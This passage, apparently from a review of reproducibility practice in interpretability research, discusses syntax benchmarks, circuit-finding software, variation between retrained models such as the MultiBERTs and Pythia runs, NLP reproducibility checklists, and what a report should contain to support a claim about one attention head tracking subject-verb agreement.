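- "found" is less surprising after "who was kicked" than after "kicked".
- Adding "who was" reduces the surprise more for "kicked" than for "forgotten".

Each SyntaxGym suite specifies which words to measure and how to compare their surprise (the negative logarithm of a word's probability), so two teams can't unknowingly choose different scoring rules. The strict conditions also lower the chance score to about 25% across the suites. However, most suites have only 20 to 30 items, and with 25 items an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Larger suites would make the format more useful for comparing similar models.

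Other benchmarks evaluate interpretability methods instead of language models. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts SyntaxGym's material into pairs of prompts and scores each method by how well its interventions change the model's output. This gives researchers a common test of whether a direction found by a probe affects the verb the model predicts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for finding circuits on a fixed set of models and tasks, but the tasks do not include subject-verb agreement.

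A method's ranking on MIB may not carry over to agreement tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, but in their copying experiment it recovered only a small part of the accuracy that ACDC recovered at the same circuit size. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so neither result refutes the other. Researchers who choose a method based on MIB still need to test the circuits it finds on their own sentences.

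### Software and released data

Shared software removes unintended differences between studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues first tried the original ACDC code, but its scores broke down on Pythia models, so they switched to a separate implementation in the AutoCircuit library. Writing only "we used ACDC" in a paper therefore doesn't identify which program produced the circuit. Shared software can also spread a questionable default to every study that uses it, as with the missing start marker in minicons, so authors should report the version and settings along with the program's name.

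Besides rounding, another reason to publish models as well as instructions for training them is that a retrained model may perform differently from the original. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models using BERT's original code and training method with small changes, on a newer copy of the training text because the original was unavailable. On most language tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of these models, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all 25 at answering questions about a passage. If the original were a 26th run of the same training, it would have the highest or lowest score on any one task about 8% of the time. Chance could therefore explain one such result among the ten or so tasks, but it is less likely to explain all the results outside the range. Sellam and colleagues suspect a mixture of chance and differences in training.

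The release contains 165 checkpoints, including 28 from different points in training for each of five runs. The collection takes up about 68 gigabytes, so storing it costs little compared with retraining the models.

Scores for individual test items take up much less space and are useful for more purposes. For BLiMP, a file with 67,000 rows could give the log probability of both sentences in each pair, along with their lengths in tokens. Without running the model, other researchers could then divide the log probabilities by length, find near-ties, compare two models on the same pairs or resample the pairs in groups, none of which they could do with only an overall accuracy. If the file gives the log probability of every token, they could also score the critical words alone.

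### Whether checklists changed practice

NLP conferences have tried to improve reporting by making authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Dodge and colleagues designed the NLP Reproducibility Checklist in 2019, and conferences adopted it the next year. Authors marked "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for items such as a link to the code, the exact number of training runs and summary statistics of the results. They had to complete the checklist but did not have to include the information in the paper.

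Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed reproducibility checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Submitting authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of items. Submissions reported hyperparameters, summary statistics and the amount of computation used more often than papers from before the checklist, though the improvement may have stopped after the first year.

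This evidence for a change in practice is weak because the earlier figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors' reports on their own work. Authors overstate what they provide. At one machine-learning conference, authors claimed to include code with 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers could confirm this for only 27.7%. Overstatement of that size could make practice appear to improve even if it had not changed. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, authors claimed to link to code in 45.9% of submissions. If they overstated this to the same degree, the true figure would be about a third.

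Authors also had little to gain from sharing code. Reviewers rated submissions with a link to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but the acceptance rates of submissions with and without a link were almost the same.

A later version, the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, also requires authors to name the section of the paper that supports each "yes" and to explain each "no". EMNLP 2025 published the completed forms for all accepted papers, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) used them to examine 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers. In the main conference, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" were empty or very short. About 6% of the forms contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depends on it.

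Many of the items concern ethics and data rights, so these figures don't measure how well authors report experiments. The 44.9% applies only to "no" answers, so it doesn't measure how often information was missing. Still, the results suggest that many authors treat the form as a formality. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, which would prevent empty answers but could just as easily lead to longer bad ones. Publishing the forms seems more promising, because readers can check a "yes" against the section the author cites.

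The checklist has one item that applies directly to training seeds, which requires authors to state whether their results come from a single run, an average or a maximum. Someone who trained only one model can answer it fully and honestly, so the checklist can reveal a lack of repeated runs but can't correct it. It has no items on circuit stability, probe controls or the choice of layer, so interpretability researchers would need to add their own.

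### A minimum report for one claim

The claim "this model tracks agreement through this head" illustrates what such additions might look like, since each part of it needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | What to report | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "This model" | Model name, training seed, checkpoint, software version and number format | Another team tests different weights or gets different rounding |
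| "tracks agreement" | The sentences and their patterns, the scoring rule, accuracy with and without a conflicting distractor, and the agreement gap for each pair | The model may follow the nearest noun, or the sentences may be too easy to show the difference |
| "through" | Necessity and sufficiency with their formulas, what replaced the head's activation, and an interval from redrawing the sentences | The head may contain the subject's number without affecting the verb |
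| "this head" | How the researcher chose it, the scores of all the other heads on the same test, and a new measurement on separate sentences | The head may have come first by luck, or many others may do as well |
| The scope of the claim | Results for new nouns, verbs and sentence patterns, and the number of training runs and checkpoints tested | Readers may apply the result to sentences or models that nobody examined |

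Researchers should choose the head, from the 128 in Pythia-1B, using separate sentences from those used to evaluate it, for the same reason they should when choosing a probe's layer. They should average the gaps over all sentences before calculating necessity and sufficiency, as Wu and colleagues recommend for faithfulness. They should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups of sentences that share a noun.

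Yao's study of Pythia-1B already provides much of this report for head L13 H7. It used separate sentences to find components and to test behaviour, gave the head's score on the lower of the two causal measures (67%), and tested a small circuit built around the head on new nouns, verbs and sentence patterns. It also compared checkpoints, but included only one training run of this size.

These results support a narrower claim than the original: "In the final checkpoint of one Pythia-1B run, head L13 H7 carries about two thirds of the effect of the subject's number on the verb, in sentences like 'The guard near the doctors is'." Another researcher could test every part of this claim on the published weights.

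A claim about Pythia models in general would need a rule that doesn't depend on the head's number, such as "one head scores at least 50%". Seven of the ten final Pythia-410M models meet this rule. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such models that would meet it is 35% to 93%. The researcher should also set the 50% threshold in advance, because two of the seven scored only 51% and 53%, and only five models would have met a threshold of 55%.

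### Cost and studies of a single model

Few groups could meet a standard of ten pretraining runs. Each of the MultiBERTs took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours, and the full set of 25 took about 43,000. BERT is tiny by current standards. Requiring ten runs of every paper would restrict research on syntax to a few companies and exclude the largest models.

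Researchers can use released collections of models instead of training their own. These include the MultiBERTs, the PolyPythias, and ten GPT-2 models with checkpoints that the Mistral project published in 2021. A researcher can develop a method on one large model and then repeat the analysis on ten small ones. However, the variation among small models is only a rough guide to the variation among large ones. Larger models gave more similar predictions in Fehlauer's study, but that study did not examine whether their internal mechanisms were also more alike.

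A study of one model can still report almost everything in the table above, because resampling sentences, changing the search settings, testing new sentence patterns or saved checkpoints, and publishing scores for each item require no new training. Such a paper should state that its intervals do not include variation between training runs.

For some questions, that omission doesn't matter. A company that wants to know whether disabling a certain attention head would damage its deployed model's grammar only needs to study that model, not versions trained from other seeds. But if it retrains the model and wants to rely on the old analysis, it would have to run the tests again on the new weights, which is much easier if the first team published its sentences, code and settings.
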